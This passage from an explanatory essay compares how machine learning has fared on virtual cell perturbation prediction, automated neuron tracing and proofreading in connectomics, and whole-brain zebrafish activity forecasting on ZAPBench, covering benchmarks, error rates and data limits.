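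Weighting also has drawbacks. In a talk, Ahlmann-Eltze and Huber (2025) pointed out that noise can swamp the signal when a score counts every gene, but that a score restricted to the genes that changed most has no negative examples, so a model could predict changes everywhere with little penalty. They also suggested predicting outcomes that people care about directly, such as how strongly a cell contracts. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, concludes that "the jury is still out" on whether foundation models do better under the newer metrics.

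### A contest modelled on CASP

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, launched the Virtual Cell Challenge in June 2025. LaPierre, a participant, describes the ambition in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge* as a CASP-style contest that would eventually lead to an AlphaFold-level breakthrough. Arc reduced the activity of 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells, measured about 300,000 cells, and withheld part of the results. More than 1,200 teams submitted predictions.

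Three scores decided the ranking. The perturbation discrimination score measured whether a prediction was closer to the right experiment than to the others. The differential expression score measured whether a model correctly identified which genes had changed. The third score was the average error across all genes. Almost every model did worse than the baseline on average error, and because the rules set no penalty for doing so, teams stopped trying to reduce that error.

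Contestants then found they could raise the discrimination score by exaggerating their predictions. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reported that transformed random data sometimes scored higher than the top models. *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans* (Chu) described a loophole in the differential expression score. Chu could make the most active genes look like the ones that had changed most by setting the activity of the untreated cells close to zero. GDT, the main score in CASP, is much harder to exploit this way, because exaggerating a protein's dimensions moves its atoms away from where they should be.

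Arc added a second prize during the contest, based on seven metrics instead of three. A team from BioMap Research won the main prize with a combination of a pretrained network and simple statistics, such as how often each gene changed in the training data. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) reports that a method from 1970 came 15th. Arc Institute concluded that the models were "not yet consistently outperforming naive baselines across all metrics".

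### New results in late 2026

The second contest set a harder and more useful task. Many cells that matter in medicine are rare or won't grow outside the body, so researchers can't easily experiment on them. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) therefore asked for predictions in cell lines for which contestants had data only on untreated cells, and scored the predictions on six metrics. The final test covered 300 genes in three such lines.

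DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese account of the results, reports that the sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.4399. Second place scored 0.3348, and the next five teams were within 0.02 of it. The top five all took the measured effect of turning down a gene in other cell lines and adjusted it for the new one. They could do this because public data from one widely used line already covered 277 of the 300 genes. Even Xaira Therapeutics, which had a foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells, combined the model's output with existing measurements.

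Arc found that the leading models were poor at predicting how cell types differ. The measured effects of turning down the same gene in different cell lines had a similarity of 0.55, but the top ten models predicted similarities of 0.77 to 0.89. They also predicted too many changes. A typical experiment significantly changed 22 to 44 genes, while Illumina's model predicted around 500. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said the models did not yet add much to a real measurement from another cell line.

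A stronger result followed on 1 December in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026). CellGemma, a model from Google and the University of Pennsylvania, was trained on 564 million cell profiles. The researchers subtracted the average response before training, so the network had to learn how each case differs from it. Across 32 tests on held-out data, CellGemma recovered 49% of the signal that was recoverable given the experimental noise. Using the average response as the prediction recovered 33%, and the best earlier model of similar breadth recovered 31%.

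The team also used CellGemma to search for drugs that would make thyroid cancer cells easier for engineered immune cells to recognise. Some of the compounds it selected worked in the laboratory, though their effects varied between cell lines. Deep models can now beat the average. But CellGemma still misses about half of the achievable signal, so cell biology does not yet have a model as accurate as AlphaFold was in 2020.

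### Why weather was easier

Two laboratories can turn down the same gene in the same cell line and get different results because their chemicals, sequencing machines or handling differ. Biologists call these differences in results batch effects. FlowState, the two independent researchers who came second in 2026, combined 222 datasets from 128 studies. The studies used different names for genes, and the pair spent much of their effort making the results comparable. Less obvious biases can remain inside a single dataset. Turbine's *Correcting Cell Count Bias Improves Perturbation Effect Estimates and Virtual Cell Models* (2026) traces one to differences in the number of cells per perturbation.

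Weather instruments also differ, and they changed a great deal over the decades that ERA5 covers. But the European centre reconciled the measurements once, for everyone, and it had a good physics model to check them against. Cell biologists have no comparable model to help them separate a batch effect from a real response, and neuroscientists have no simulated brain that could fill the gaps in their recordings.

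The cell datasets are also less varied than their size suggests. Arc's 300,000 cells in 2025 covered 300 perturbations in one cell line, or about a thousand cells per perturbation. Measuring another cell after the same perturbation mostly makes the estimate of its effect more precise, much as another near-duplicate structure added little to AlphaFold's training. The datasets used to fine-tune CellGemma covered 15,905 perturbations in 235 cell lines, a small fraction of the possible combinations.

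| Condition | Weather | Virtual cells |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed input and output | Met: the same quantities on the same grid every time | Partly met: genes, drugs and cell types vary from one version of the task to another |
| Many independent solved examples | Met: about 57,000 six-hourly snapshots in GraphCast's training years, though neighbouring ones are similar | Partly met: many cells, few distinct perturbations |
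| Agreed score on unseen cases | Met | Partly met: a blind test since 2025, but no settled score |
| Answer recoverable from the input | Met for about two weeks | Unknown |
| Result useful on its own | Met | Met |

Chaos limits weather forecasts to about two weeks because small errors in the estimate of today's atmosphere grow until the forecast is useless. Nobody knows the equivalent limit for models of cells. RNA counts leave out much of a cell's state, including which proteins are active, so two cells with similar counts might respond differently to the same perturbation. When a model fails, researchers can't easily tell whether it needed more examples or the input lacked the information needed for the prediction.

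Both fields are useful, so usefulness can't explain the difference between them. Too few distinct examples, an unsettled score and an incomplete input could each have held virtual cells back, and these two cases aren't enough to separate their effects. The second test by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues suggests that the shortage of examples mattered, since perturbation data improved predictions while data on ordinary cells barely did. Brain modeling could face the same shortage. A working brain model also has to predict responses to untried interventions, and most recordings of neural activity come from animals whose neurons nobody has silenced or excited.

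## Tracing neurons in microscope images

Tracing neurons is the stage of emulation most like predicting protein structure. The software takes a stack of grey images and labels every point, and people have already worked out the right answer at hundreds of thousands of difficult places. Researchers therefore have plenty of examples, unlike the cell biologists trying to predict the effects of switching off genes, who had too few distinct ones. People still spend years correcting the software's tracing, because a usable map can contain very few mistakes.

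Neurons are hard to trace because of their shape. A cell body may be a few hundredths of a millimetre across, while its axon branches and can end many millimetres away. If the tissue is imaged in slices 20 nanometres thick, one millimetre of axon passes through 50,000 images. A program that picked the right outline in the next image 99.99% of the time, with every step independent, would follow fewer than one axon in a hundred to the end of that millimetre.

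### Growing a neuron from one point

Early programs worked in two steps. A neural network estimated how likely each point in the image was to lie on a boundary between cells, and a second program grouped the points between boundaries into segments. Training improved only the boundary estimates, so it barely penalized the network for missing a few boundary points, even if the gap later caused the second program to join two neurons.

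Januszewski, Maitin-Shepard and colleagues (2016), in *Flood-Filling Networks*, replaced both steps with a single network that traces one neuron at a time:

1. The program picks a starting point, or seed, as far as possible from anything that looks like a boundary.

2. The network receives a block of the image around the seed, 33 × 33 × 17 voxels (three-dimensional pixels), or about a third of a micrometre on each side. It also receives a mask, a block of the same size that holds the current probability that each voxel belongs to this neuron. At first the mask marks only the seed.

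3. The network outputs a new probability for every voxel in the block, which extends the mask outwards from the seed.

4. The program looks for places to go next, eight voxels away in each direction (four along the axis where the voxels are longer). Wherever the mask there reaches 0.9, it adds the location to a queue. It then moves the block to the next location in the queue and runs the network again.

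5. When the queue is empty, all the voxels with a probability of at least 0.9 become one segment, and the program starts on another seed.

Training compares the mask with a neuron that a person has labelled by hand. The loss, added up over the voxels in the block, is

L = −Σ [ m log v + (1 − m) log(1 − v) ]

where v is the predicted probability and m is the target, 0.95 inside the neuron and 0.05 outside. For a voxel inside the neuron, a prediction of 0.95 costs about 0.2 and a prediction of 0.05 costs about 2.8. The network makes several moves in each training example and sees its own earlier mask every time, so it can learn to correct its mistakes before they spread.

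The program also has a built-in bias against joining two cells. After the first update, once a voxel's probability has fallen below 0.5, it cannot rise again.

The hand-labelled examples were 33 small blocks from a songbird's brain, less than 0.03% of the full set of images. For a test, people traced every fragment in a separate block as a chain of points, which gave 5,234 short links with a total length of about a millimetre. A link counted as correct only if both of its ends fell in the same segment and that segment contained no points from another neuron. The flood-filling network got 98.5% of the links right and merged no neurons. The best older method got 96.3% right, and 1.7% of its links lay in merged segments. The new network needed about 33 times as much computing as the older boundary network. The test was also very small, since a single mouse axon can be longer than all of its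 links combined.

### Splits and merges

Some tracing errors come from flaws in the images, such as the missing slices, damaged slices and uneven staining listed in *ConnectomeBench* (Brown, Kirjner and colleagues, 2025). Others come from the software, which can lose track of a neuron where it becomes extremely thin.

A touch-sensing neuron might have an axon that makes 500 synapses onto other cells. If the software splits the axon halfway along, the map shows a neuron with 250 synapses and a loose fragment with the other 250. The map is incomplete, but the 250 connections it shows for the neuron are real. If the software instead merges the axon with a neighbouring neuron that drives a leg muscle, the map contains a cell that doesn't exist, which senses touch and moves the leg directly. Every pathway through either neuron appears to run through both, and an emulation built from the map would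 send signals along routes the animal never had. A second merge elsewhere on the same cell would add a third neuron and all its connections.

Merges are also harder to repair than splits. A proofreader can fix a split by confirming that two fragments belong together, but fixing a merge requires noticing it, finding where the two cells meet and deciding which branches belong to each. Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) explain in *Autoproof* that laboratories therefore often set their software to make fewer merges, even though this produces more splits. This leaves proofreaders with many fragments. The automatic segmentation of a male fruit fly's nervous system had roughly 90 million segments, while the finished map has about 167,000 neurons.

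Laboratories studying mammalian brains often proofread only the neurons they need. For *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, researchers cleaned and extended the axons of 148 neurons by hand, 84 fully and 64 partially. The dendrites, which receive signals, were mostly complete but often contained false merges. For most dendrites, the team relied on NEURD, a program that corrects these merges using hand-written rules about neuron shapes.

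### Joining the fragments

A flood-filling network judges each step from a tiny piece of the image, so it can miss mistakes that are obvious only in a wider view. *Global Neuron Shape Reasoning with Point Affinity Transformers* (Troidl, Knittel and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a network that takes the overall shape of one or more neurons as a cloud of points and estimates whether any two points belong to the same neuron.

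PATHFINDER also uses shape. It starts from a segmentation with too many splits and proposes ways to assemble the fragments into neurons. At each place along a proposed neuron, a classifier called SHAPE takes points from the surface within 10 micrometres and scores how plausible the shape is. This region is about 60 times as wide as the block the 2016 network took as input. PATHFINDER searches the combinations of fragments for the best overall reconstruction, rejecting joins that score below a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces merge errors but leaves more splits.

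The correct examples for training SHAPE came from 1,795 axons that people had proofread in a piece of mouse cortex. The developers made the incorrect ones by joining fragments of different axons. Each pair of axons can supply many wrong joins, so a modest number of proofread neurons can yield a large training set.

In a test on all the axons in that piece of cortex, PATHFINDER's error rate was about a tenth of the best earlier method's, though the test covered only one volume of tissue. Its developers project that proofreaders could work up to 84 times faster than earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain, but nobody has proofread a whole mouse brain by either method.

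### Training on synthetic neurons

SHAPE improves with more proofread axons, but these take a lot of human work to produce. Rieger, Lueckmann and colleagues (2026), in *MoGen*, tried generating artificial ones. MoGen starts with a cloud of 8,192 random points and moves them step by step until they form a piece of a neuron. In training, it sees mixtures of a random cloud x₀ and a real fragment x₁:

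xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the real fragment. The network learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction each point must move. It can then generate a new shape, one not found in any scan, by starting from a new random cloud and moving the points in the directions it predicts.

For PATHFINDER, the team used MoGen to generate only wrong joins, because MoGen sometimes produces defective shapes, with loops or floating pieces. SHAPE would learn to accept these defects if the shapes were labelled as correct neurons, but a defective shape labelled as a wrong join is usually still a valid example of something to reject.

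The researchers replaced 10% of the wrong joins in SHAPE's training data with synthetic ones, drawn from a pool of 126 million. PATHFINDER's errors fell from 0.7947 to 0.7595 per millimetre of axon, a reduction of 4.4%. In *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, Januszewski and Rieger (2026) report that most of the reduction was in merges. SHAPE's F1 score (which combines missed errors and false alarms) on a validation set rose from 93.9% with only real examples to 94.6% with 10% synthetic, but fell to 93.7% with half synthetic and 66.7% with only synthetic.

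AlphaFold could use a much larger share of artificial examples because its predictions were for real protein sequences. MoGen learned from the same few thousand axons as SHAPE, so it could generate variations of those shapes but could not give SHAPE examples of a kind of axon missing from the original data.

Rieger and colleagues estimate that the improvement would save 157 person-years of proofreading for a whole mouse brain. They start from 300,000 person-years, the lower estimate in a 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, divide it by 84 to allow for PATHFINDER, and take 4.4% of the result. Their estimate is only as reliable as the 300,000 and the 84. By the same calculation, about 3,400 person-years of proofreading would remain after both improvements, or 34 years for a staff of a hundred.

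### Yes-or-no questions from old corrections

Much of proofreading consists of deciding whether two fragments belong to the same neuron (a split error) or whether one segment contains two neurons (a merge error). In 2025, Brown, Kirjner and colleagues tested general language models on such decisions, giving them pictures of the three-dimensional shapes but no special training. The best models reached 75 to 85% accuracy on split errors, where guessing would score 50%, but generally did badly on merge errors.

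*ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) followed this with a dataset large enough for training. It contains 716,485 decisions by expert proofreaders, with more than 4.5 million images, from maps of mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue. A single network trained on it reached human-level accuracy at correcting splits and identifying merges. The network used both the microscope images and the three-dimensional shapes, and more data of either kind improved it.

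In *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics*, Li, Wang and colleagues (September 2026) tested language models that accept images on the same dataset. For a possible split, they coloured one fragment red and the other blue in four views of the tissue and asked whether the two belonged to the same neuron. For a possible merge, they coloured a single segment red in three of these views and asked whether it was one neuron. They left out the fourth view because the dataset's creators had used the corrected segmentation to choose its angle, so the angle would have given away the answer.

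Their score was balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on "yes" cases and on "no" cases. A model that always answers "yes" gets 50%. Before fine-tuning, the three open models in the full test scored about 50%. After fine-tuning on the dataset's training examples, they scored about 94 to 95% on splits and 90 to 91% on merges. The much smaller network that came with the dataset scored 94.2% on splits and 91.1% on merges.

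The researchers also tried two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on a smaller set of mouse and fly sites. The models scored between 57% and 73% without examples and between 62% and 76% with four. General ability helped a little, but a few thousand labelled corrections helped far more. A laboratory can automate these decisions with a narrow tool, and Li and colleagues note that the small networks are also cheaper to run.

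Larger models did have an advantage on species they had not seen in training. Li and colleagues trained several models on 3,000 mouse sites and 3,000 fly sites for each task, then tested them on human and zebrafish tissue:

| Task and species | Best fine-tuned language model | Best specialist network |
|---|---|---|
| Splits, human | 83.1% | 85.4% |
| Splits, zebrafish | 88.0% | 89.3% |
| Merges, human | 77.3% | 66.9% |
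| Merges, zebrafish | 82.7% | 74.7% |

These scores aren't directly comparable with the 90 to 91% on merges, because the models had far less training data. On mouse and fly merges, the best language models from this smaller experiment scored 84.6% and 80.1%. The specialists did about as well on those two species but lost much more accuracy on human tissue.

### When real errors are rare

Whether a score of 91% is good enough depends on how common errors are, because someone looking for merges has to search the whole map, most of which is correct.

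Suppose 1 site in 100 contains a real merge, and the network is right 91% of the time both where there is a merge and where there isn't. Among 10,000 sites, it would correctly flag 91 of the 100 merges and wrongly flag 891 of the other 9,900 sites. Only about 9% of the 982 flagged sites would contain a merge. The true share of sites with merges depends on the segmentation software and on how a laboratory chooses which sites to check.

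In general, the share of alarms that are real is

P = ap / (ap + (1 − a)(1 − p))

where a is the network's accuracy and p is the share of sites with an error. With p at 1%, the network would need an accuracy of 99% before even half of its alarms were real.

A network with 91% accuracy would still save labour. Proofreaders who checked the 982 sites it flagged, instead of all 10,000, would do about a tenth of the work and find 91 of the 100 merges. But the laboratory couldn't let the network make the cuts itself, because it would cut healthy neurons in almost ten places for every merge it repaired.

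Splits are easier to automate, because the segmentation software already lists where they are likely to be. In the list Huang and colleagues used, 20% of the suggested joins were correct. At that rate, even the 91% network would be correct on about 72% of the joins it recommended. Their own program, Autoproof, did better. Proofreaders could find 90% of the correct joins by checking only the fifth of the list that it ranked highest.

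They then used Autoproof on about a million loose fragments from the male fly that nobody had examined. The program joined 200,000 of them to neurons without a person checking each one, which saved an estimated four person-years of work. Based on a sample that proofreaders reviewed, the team expected fewer than 3% of the joins to be wrong. That could still mean several thousand new merge errors, but each fragment had at most 100 synapses, which limited the damage from a wrong join.

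A network can safely work alone only if its confidence is reliable, so that people can check the doubtful cases. The network trained on ConnectomeBench2 was well calibrated on data like its training data, meaning its confidence matched how often it was right. Its calibration and accuracy both got worse on unfamiliar data. Brown and colleagues could predict where this would happen by measuring how far the new data differed from the training data, and a laboratory could use this measure to decide where to collect more labels.

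### The work that remains

FlyWire, the first complete map of an adult fly's brain, took about three million edits and an estimated 33 person-years of proofreading. The map has about 140,000 neurons, so this was about 21 edits per neuron.

Mapping the male fly took longer. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) describes a map of 166,691 neurons in its brain and nerve cord. Seven electron microscopes collected the images over 13 months, flood-filling networks traced the neurons, and people then spent about 44 person-years proofreading the tracing. The final paper appeared in *Cell* in September 2026. In their announcement, *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) call the male fly's map the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. Google's team had released a fully automatic tracing of a female fly's brain in 2019, so going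 from a first automatic tracing to two finished, checked maps took years. Januszewski and Jain list a fully proofread map of the zebrafish brain among the projects still to come.

At 2,000 hours per person-year, proofreading the male fly took about half an hour per neuron. The Wellcome estimate for the mouse works out to more than eight hours per neuron, which is reasonable because mouse neurons are much longer. If PATHFINDER cut that time by a factor of 84, checking a mouse neuron would take about six minutes, a fifth of the time a fly neuron took. That is a lot to expect based on results from one small piece of cortex.

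Even a finished map leaves out many connections. In the male fly, proofreaders assigned 94% of the sending sides of synapses to a neuron, but only 42% of the receiving sides. Both sides belong to a proofread neuron in 40.1% of connections. Most of the rest end on small, unattached fragments. If the missing connections were a random sample, a modeller could still estimate which neurons connect most strongly. But if the thin branches of some cell types are harder to trace than those of others, the map will understate those cells' inputs, and so will any emulation built from it.

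Software also has to find the synapses. In the male fly, about 18% of the synaptic sites it detected were false, and it missed about 19% of the real ones. Fine-tuned language models could help check the detections. In Li and colleagues' tests, the best model classified marked spots as synapses or non-synapses with 93.5% accuracy in mouse tissue, but only 85.5% in fly tissue.

Mapping neurons has nevertheless become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of the original worm map at about $16,500 per neuron and that of recent zebrafish projects at about $100. They credit faster electron microscopes as well as AI, so the 165-fold drop isn't all due to software. It is also weak evidence about costs in mammals, whose neurons are larger and more complicated. E11 Bio (2024), a research organisation, lists proofreading as by far the largest cost of a mouse connectome and wants to reduce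 it by giving each neuron its own protein barcode.

### Labels as a by-product

Proofreading is expensive, but it produces training data at almost no extra cost. The software that proofreaders use keeps every version of the segmentation. When someone joins two fragments, it records which fragments they were and where they met. A programmer can later retrieve the version from before the join and use it as a training example with a known answer. Suggested joins that proofreaders rejected become negative examples.

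Huang and colleagues trained Autoproof on 40,000 decisions that proofreaders had already made while mapping the male fly, so nobody had to label data for the program. Neuroscientists correct neuron tracings because they want to study the wiring, and machine-learning researchers can then use the corrections. The Protein Data Bank grew in much the same way.

Some of these labels may be wrong, because proofreaders don't find every error and the dataset treats any site that nobody edited as correct. The corrections also reflect the mistakes of particular segmentation programs. Better software will make different mistakes, and old corrections may teach a network little about them. Huang and colleagues suggest retraining during each mapping project, as new decisions come in.

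### How tracing fits the five conditions

The form of the input and output hardly changes from one brain to the next, even though the images do. Laboratories use different microscopes, stains and resolutions, which partly explains why networks do worse on unfamiliar tissue. The male fly's images have voxels 8 nanometres on every side, while some widely used fly images are sharper within each slice but come from slices 40 nanometres thick. Researchers can still combine labels from different species in a single dataset, which cell biologists struggled to do with gene activity data.

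There are also plenty of solved examples, with hundreds of thousands of decisions from four maps. These examples are not fully independent, because a network may be trained on many sites from the same neuron, stained on the same day and cut with the same knife. They are also unevenly distributed across species. Only 114 of the roughly 46,000 merge sites in Li and colleagues' full test came from human or zebrafish tissue, so the merge scores almost entirely reflect performance on mice and flies.

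Tracing falls furthest short on the condition of having an agreed blind test. ConnectomeBench2 gives everyone the same held-out sites and the same score, but the answers are public, and nobody runs a regular contest on unpublished brains as CASP does on unpublished protein structures. Tracing scores also measure different things. Balanced accuracy on selected sites can't be converted into the number of errors left per millimetre of axon, and neither measure gives the share of synapses with both ends attached.

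The correct tracing can nearly always be recovered from the images, because they show the membranes between cells. But when Huang and colleagues asked two proofreaders to judge a sample of difficult joins, the proofreaders sometimes disagreed or marked a join as impossible to determine. Training can't recover an axon from a lost slice, but different images of the same tissue might, so this is a problem for scanning more than for software.

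Finally, partial results are useful because neuroscientists can study one circuit without waiting for the rest of the brain. Three other papers using the male fly map came out on the same day as the map.

Tracing therefore nearly meets all five conditions, and the networks have improved about as much as one would hope. It still hasn't had a success like AlphaFold's in 2020, largely because its users need a much lower error rate. A biologist can work with a protein structure in which most atoms are slightly out of place. At PATHFINDER's best rate of 0.76 errors per millimetre of axon, a tracing of one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, which has several kilometres of wiring, would still contain millions of errors.

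## Predicting the activity of a whole zebrafish brain

A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but not when they are active. An emulation has to reproduce the activity too, so modellers need a way to test whether it does. Protein researchers had CASP to test their structure predictions, and weather forecasters had WeatherBench, a public benchmark that sped up the development of machine-learning forecasts. Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) cited the progress in both fields when they proposed *ZAPBench*, a similar benchmark for the brain.

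ZAPBench is short for Zebrafish Activity Prediction Benchmark. Google Research built it with Harvard University and the Janelia Research Campus. A program receives a stretch of recorded activity from more than 70,000 neurons in one young fish and must forecast the next half minute.

### Recording 70,000 neurons

A zebrafish larva is transparent and has a tiny brain, so a microscope can image almost all the way through it. According to Lueckmann and colleagues, it is the only vertebrate whose whole brain researchers can currently record at the level of single cells. An earlier contest to forecast brain activity in the mouse covered less than 0.1% of that animal's neurons. *Improving brain models with ZAPBench* (Lückmann and Januszewski, 2025) notes that six-day-old zebrafish larvae can hunt small prey, adjust to moving currents and remember dangerous places, which also gives researchers plenty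 of behaviour to study.

The fish carried an added gene for GCaMP, a protein that glows when it binds calcium, which flows into neurons when they are active. The team paralysed the fish, held it in a gel and attached electrodes to the motor nerves in its tail. When the fish tried to swim, software moved a pattern of stripes projected beneath it, as if the fish were travelling through water. Meanwhile, two laser beams swept out a thin sheet of light that lit one layer of the brain at a time, and a camera photographed each layer from above. A full pass through 72 layers took 914 milliseconds. Two hours of recording produced 7,879 three-dimensional images.

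The brain shifted and stretched during the session, so the team had to warp every image back onto a common reference. A modified flood-filling network, trained on about 2,000 hand-labelled cell bodies, then picked out 71,721 neurons. For each one, the team averaged the brightness inside the cell and expressed it as a change from the recent baseline:

ΔF/F = (F − F₀) / F₀

Here F is the brightness and F₀ is the baseline. A value of 0.1 means the cell is glowing 10% more brightly than usual.

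Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the recording probably covers 70 to 80% of the fish's neurons. A newer wiring map of the same fish contains about 140,000 neurons, which would lower the share to about half, although the map includes some tissue that the light microscope didn't image.

### The forecasting task

A program gets either 4 time steps of past activity (just under four seconds) or 256 steps (about four minutes). It must predict every neuron's activity over the next 32 steps (about 29 seconds). It may also use the neurons' positions and a description of what the fish sees, including during the forecast period.

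The recording covers nine conditions:

| Condition | What the fish saw |
|---|---|
| Gain | Drifting stripes that responded strongly or weakly to its swimming |
| Dots | Flickering dots that sometimes all moved to the right |
| Flash | Light and dark, alternating every 30 seconds |
| Taxis | Light or dark on the left and right sides separately |
| Turning | Stripes drifting in four directions |
| Position | A brief forward push, a pause, then a steady drift |
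| Open loop | Stripes drifting forward however hard it swam |
| Rotation | Stripes rotating one way, then the other |
| Dark | Nothing |

The team kept the taxis condition out of training to test whether a program could predict brain activity under a new kind of stimulus. They split the data from each other condition into 70% for training, 10% for choosing between models and 20% for the final test.

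The score is the mean absolute error. For each number of steps ahead, h, it is

MAE(h) = average of | predicted ΔF/F − actual ΔF/F |

over all the neurons and all the test periods. Lower is better.

On this measure, a program can score better by predicting that a usually quiet neuron is never active than by predicting its average activity. Suppose a neuron stays at 0 nine times out of ten and jumps to 0.2 at unpredictable moments. Always forecasting 0 gives an average error of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, while always forecasting the neuron's true average, 0.02, gives an average error of 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.036. Lueckmann and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is limited and suggest adding others, such as whether the predicted activity fluctuates at realistic frequencies.

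### How well the models did

The benchmark compares trained models with two simple baselines. The mean baseline takes a neuron's average over recent steps and repeats it for the whole forecast. The stimulus baseline ignores recent activity and uses the neuron's average response at the same point in other repeats of the stimulus. Most of the trained models did better than both. The benchmark's charts plot average errors on a scale from 0.015 to 0.035, or 1.5 to 3.5% of a neuron's baseline brightness.

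A video model was the most accurate when given only four steps of past activity. Immer, Lueckmann and colleagues (2025) trained it on the three-dimensional images themselves in *Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video*, so it had access to the neurons' positions and to the light between them. Its advantage was largest for predictions one step ahead. Training it first on recordings from other zebrafish made almost no difference, even with ten times more data, though the team had expected it to help. Reducing the resolution of the images by up to four times sometimes improved its predictions.

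With 256 steps of past activity, the video model and three of the four time-series models forecast about equally well. One of these, Time-Mix, applies the same learned formula to every neuron and uses only that neuron's own past activity. A model with no connections between neurons therefore forecast the brain's activity about as well as any other, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to learn how a brain works from such forecasts.

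Duan, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *POCO*, tried to make better use of the other neurons by adding a summary of the whole population to a single-neuron forecaster. On ZAPBench, POCO matched the video model with short context and did worse with long context. They also tested it on older zebrafish recordings, using the score

1 − (model's squared error) / (squared error from copying the last value)

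so that 0 is no better than copying and 1 is perfect. In one set of recordings, the population summary raised the score from 0.417 to 0.429. In another, the score was 0.251 with the summary and 0.254 without it.

Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) reported a bigger improvement in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*. Their system uses a general language model to write narrow forecasting programs, scores them, and keeps rewriting the promising ones. With short context, the best program had a lower error than every earlier model, including the video model, except when predicting one step ahead. A second search produced a program that had the lowest error there too. Both programs made good use of information from other neurons. They trained in under two hours on one modest graphics processor, while the video model needed 36 hours on 16 much faster ones.

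Aygün and colleagues also asked the system for a more biologically realistic model, and it produced one that simulates each neuron's voltage with the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, a standard description of how charged particles flow through a cell's membrane. The team had no wiring map, so a separate network learned a correction to stand in for the missing connections. Despite its greater realism, the model's forecasts didn't beat the video model's, though they were competitive with those of the original time-series models.

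Other recent work has focused on combining data from multiple fish. *Deep probabilistic model synthesis enables unified modeling of whole-brain neural activity* (2026) uses older recordings to build a shared model of different fish. *CAPT* (2026) includes 15 whole-brain sessions from 12 fish, with about 494,000 neurons in total. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) reports an error below 0.02, which can't be compared with the ZAPBench scores because the model predicts the probability of a spike and uses different recordings.

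### Where and when forecasts fail

Forecasts get worse with every step. With short context, fewer than half of the original training runs (53 of 120) beat the stimulus baseline at 32 steps ahead. The baseline doesn't use the current state of the brain, so at that distance most of the models predicted activity no better than a lookup table of typical responses.

On the held-out taxis condition, the video model kept its advantage when predicting one step ahead but lost it when predicting further ahead. Another model, TiDE, did badly because it relied on descriptions of the stimulus, and the descriptions for this condition were not in its training data.

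Errors also cluster in space and tend to be higher in the pallium, a region at the upper front of the brain that is thought to correspond to the mammalian hippocampus and probably helps with learning and memory. The errors may be higher there because activity depends more on the fish's history than on the stripes in front of it, or because the neurons are more active, which leaves more room for error on this measure.

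Nobody knows how much of the error is unavoidable. Some of it must be, because synapses release their chemicals partly at random and the team didn't control what the fish smelled or felt. Researchers could estimate this error by showing a fish the same stimulus many times and measuring how much its responses vary, but Immer and colleagues say the recording has too few repeats for this. Unlike CASP, ZAPBench has no known score that counts as good enough, so a model with a low error could be close to perfect or still missing most of the predictable activity.

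### The same fish's wiring

After the recording, the team stained and sliced the fish's brain and imaged it with an electron microscope. The dataset, Fish Fire&Wire, links each neuron's wiring to its activity. Google Research's *Open datasets* calls it the first complete connectome of a vertebrate and dates the draft to 2026. The dataset includes sensory cells in the ears, nose and skin as well as the outputs to muscles, so a modeller can follow a signal from stimulus to movement.

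The map has about 140,000 neurons, according to Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire*, and proofreading will take around 35 person-years in total. Laboratories can request the current snapshot if they agree not to submit papers or preprints based on it before 1 December 2027. The aim is to let the groups see what others are working on and collaborate. No published result on the real fish yet shows whether the connectome improves the forecasts, which is the most interesting question, and the condition means that outside results are at least a year away.

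### A trial run in a simulated fish

The nearest evidence comes from *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026), which used a virtual zebrafish with a swimming body, two cameras for eyes, and a circuit that turns visual motion into movement. The researchers recorded 36 units of this circuit while the fish watched four kinds of moving pattern. Because the circuit is a program, they knew every connection in it and could check whether a forecaster had found the right ones.

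They used the same kind of language-model search as Aygün's team, training on three of the patterns and holding out the fourth. The best program's error on those three was almost ten times lower than that of standard forecasting models, but its accuracy fell sharply on the fourth. The program also got the circuit wrong, because it had the neurons in one layer driving one another, while in the simulator they respond to signals from the layer before.

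They then ran the search again with a wiring diagram that showed which connections exist, but not how strong they are or whether they excite or inhibit. They also gave it hints about the circuit's layers and the role of the sensory signals. The best program performed much better on the new pattern than before. It correctly identified which connections excite and which inhibit, and its error in estimating the connections' effects was more than 30 times smaller.

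In another experiment, Lueckmann and colleagues removed the true circuit's sensory input and found that its forecasts were worse than predicting the average. Without input, activity in the circuit dies away, whereas in the recording the moving patterns kept it going. Any forecasting contest that omits the input could therefore rank a perfect model of the circuit below a trivial one.

They recommend changing ZAPBench accordingly. Once the connectome shows which neurons are sensory, the benchmark could give a program those neurons' activity and require it to predict activity in the rest of the brain. They would also rank models mainly by how well the models handle new stimuli or perturbations, and build the wiring into the models from the start.

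The real fish will be much harder to predict. The simulated circuit has 36 units, all recorded without noise every millisecond, and an exact wiring diagram. For the real fish, modellers have a draft map and a noisy recording of perhaps half the neurons, taken about once a second. The simulation makes it plausible that modellers could predict much of the brain's activity from wiring alone, without measurements of synaptic strength, but it can't show that this will work in the real fish.

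### Three tests of understanding

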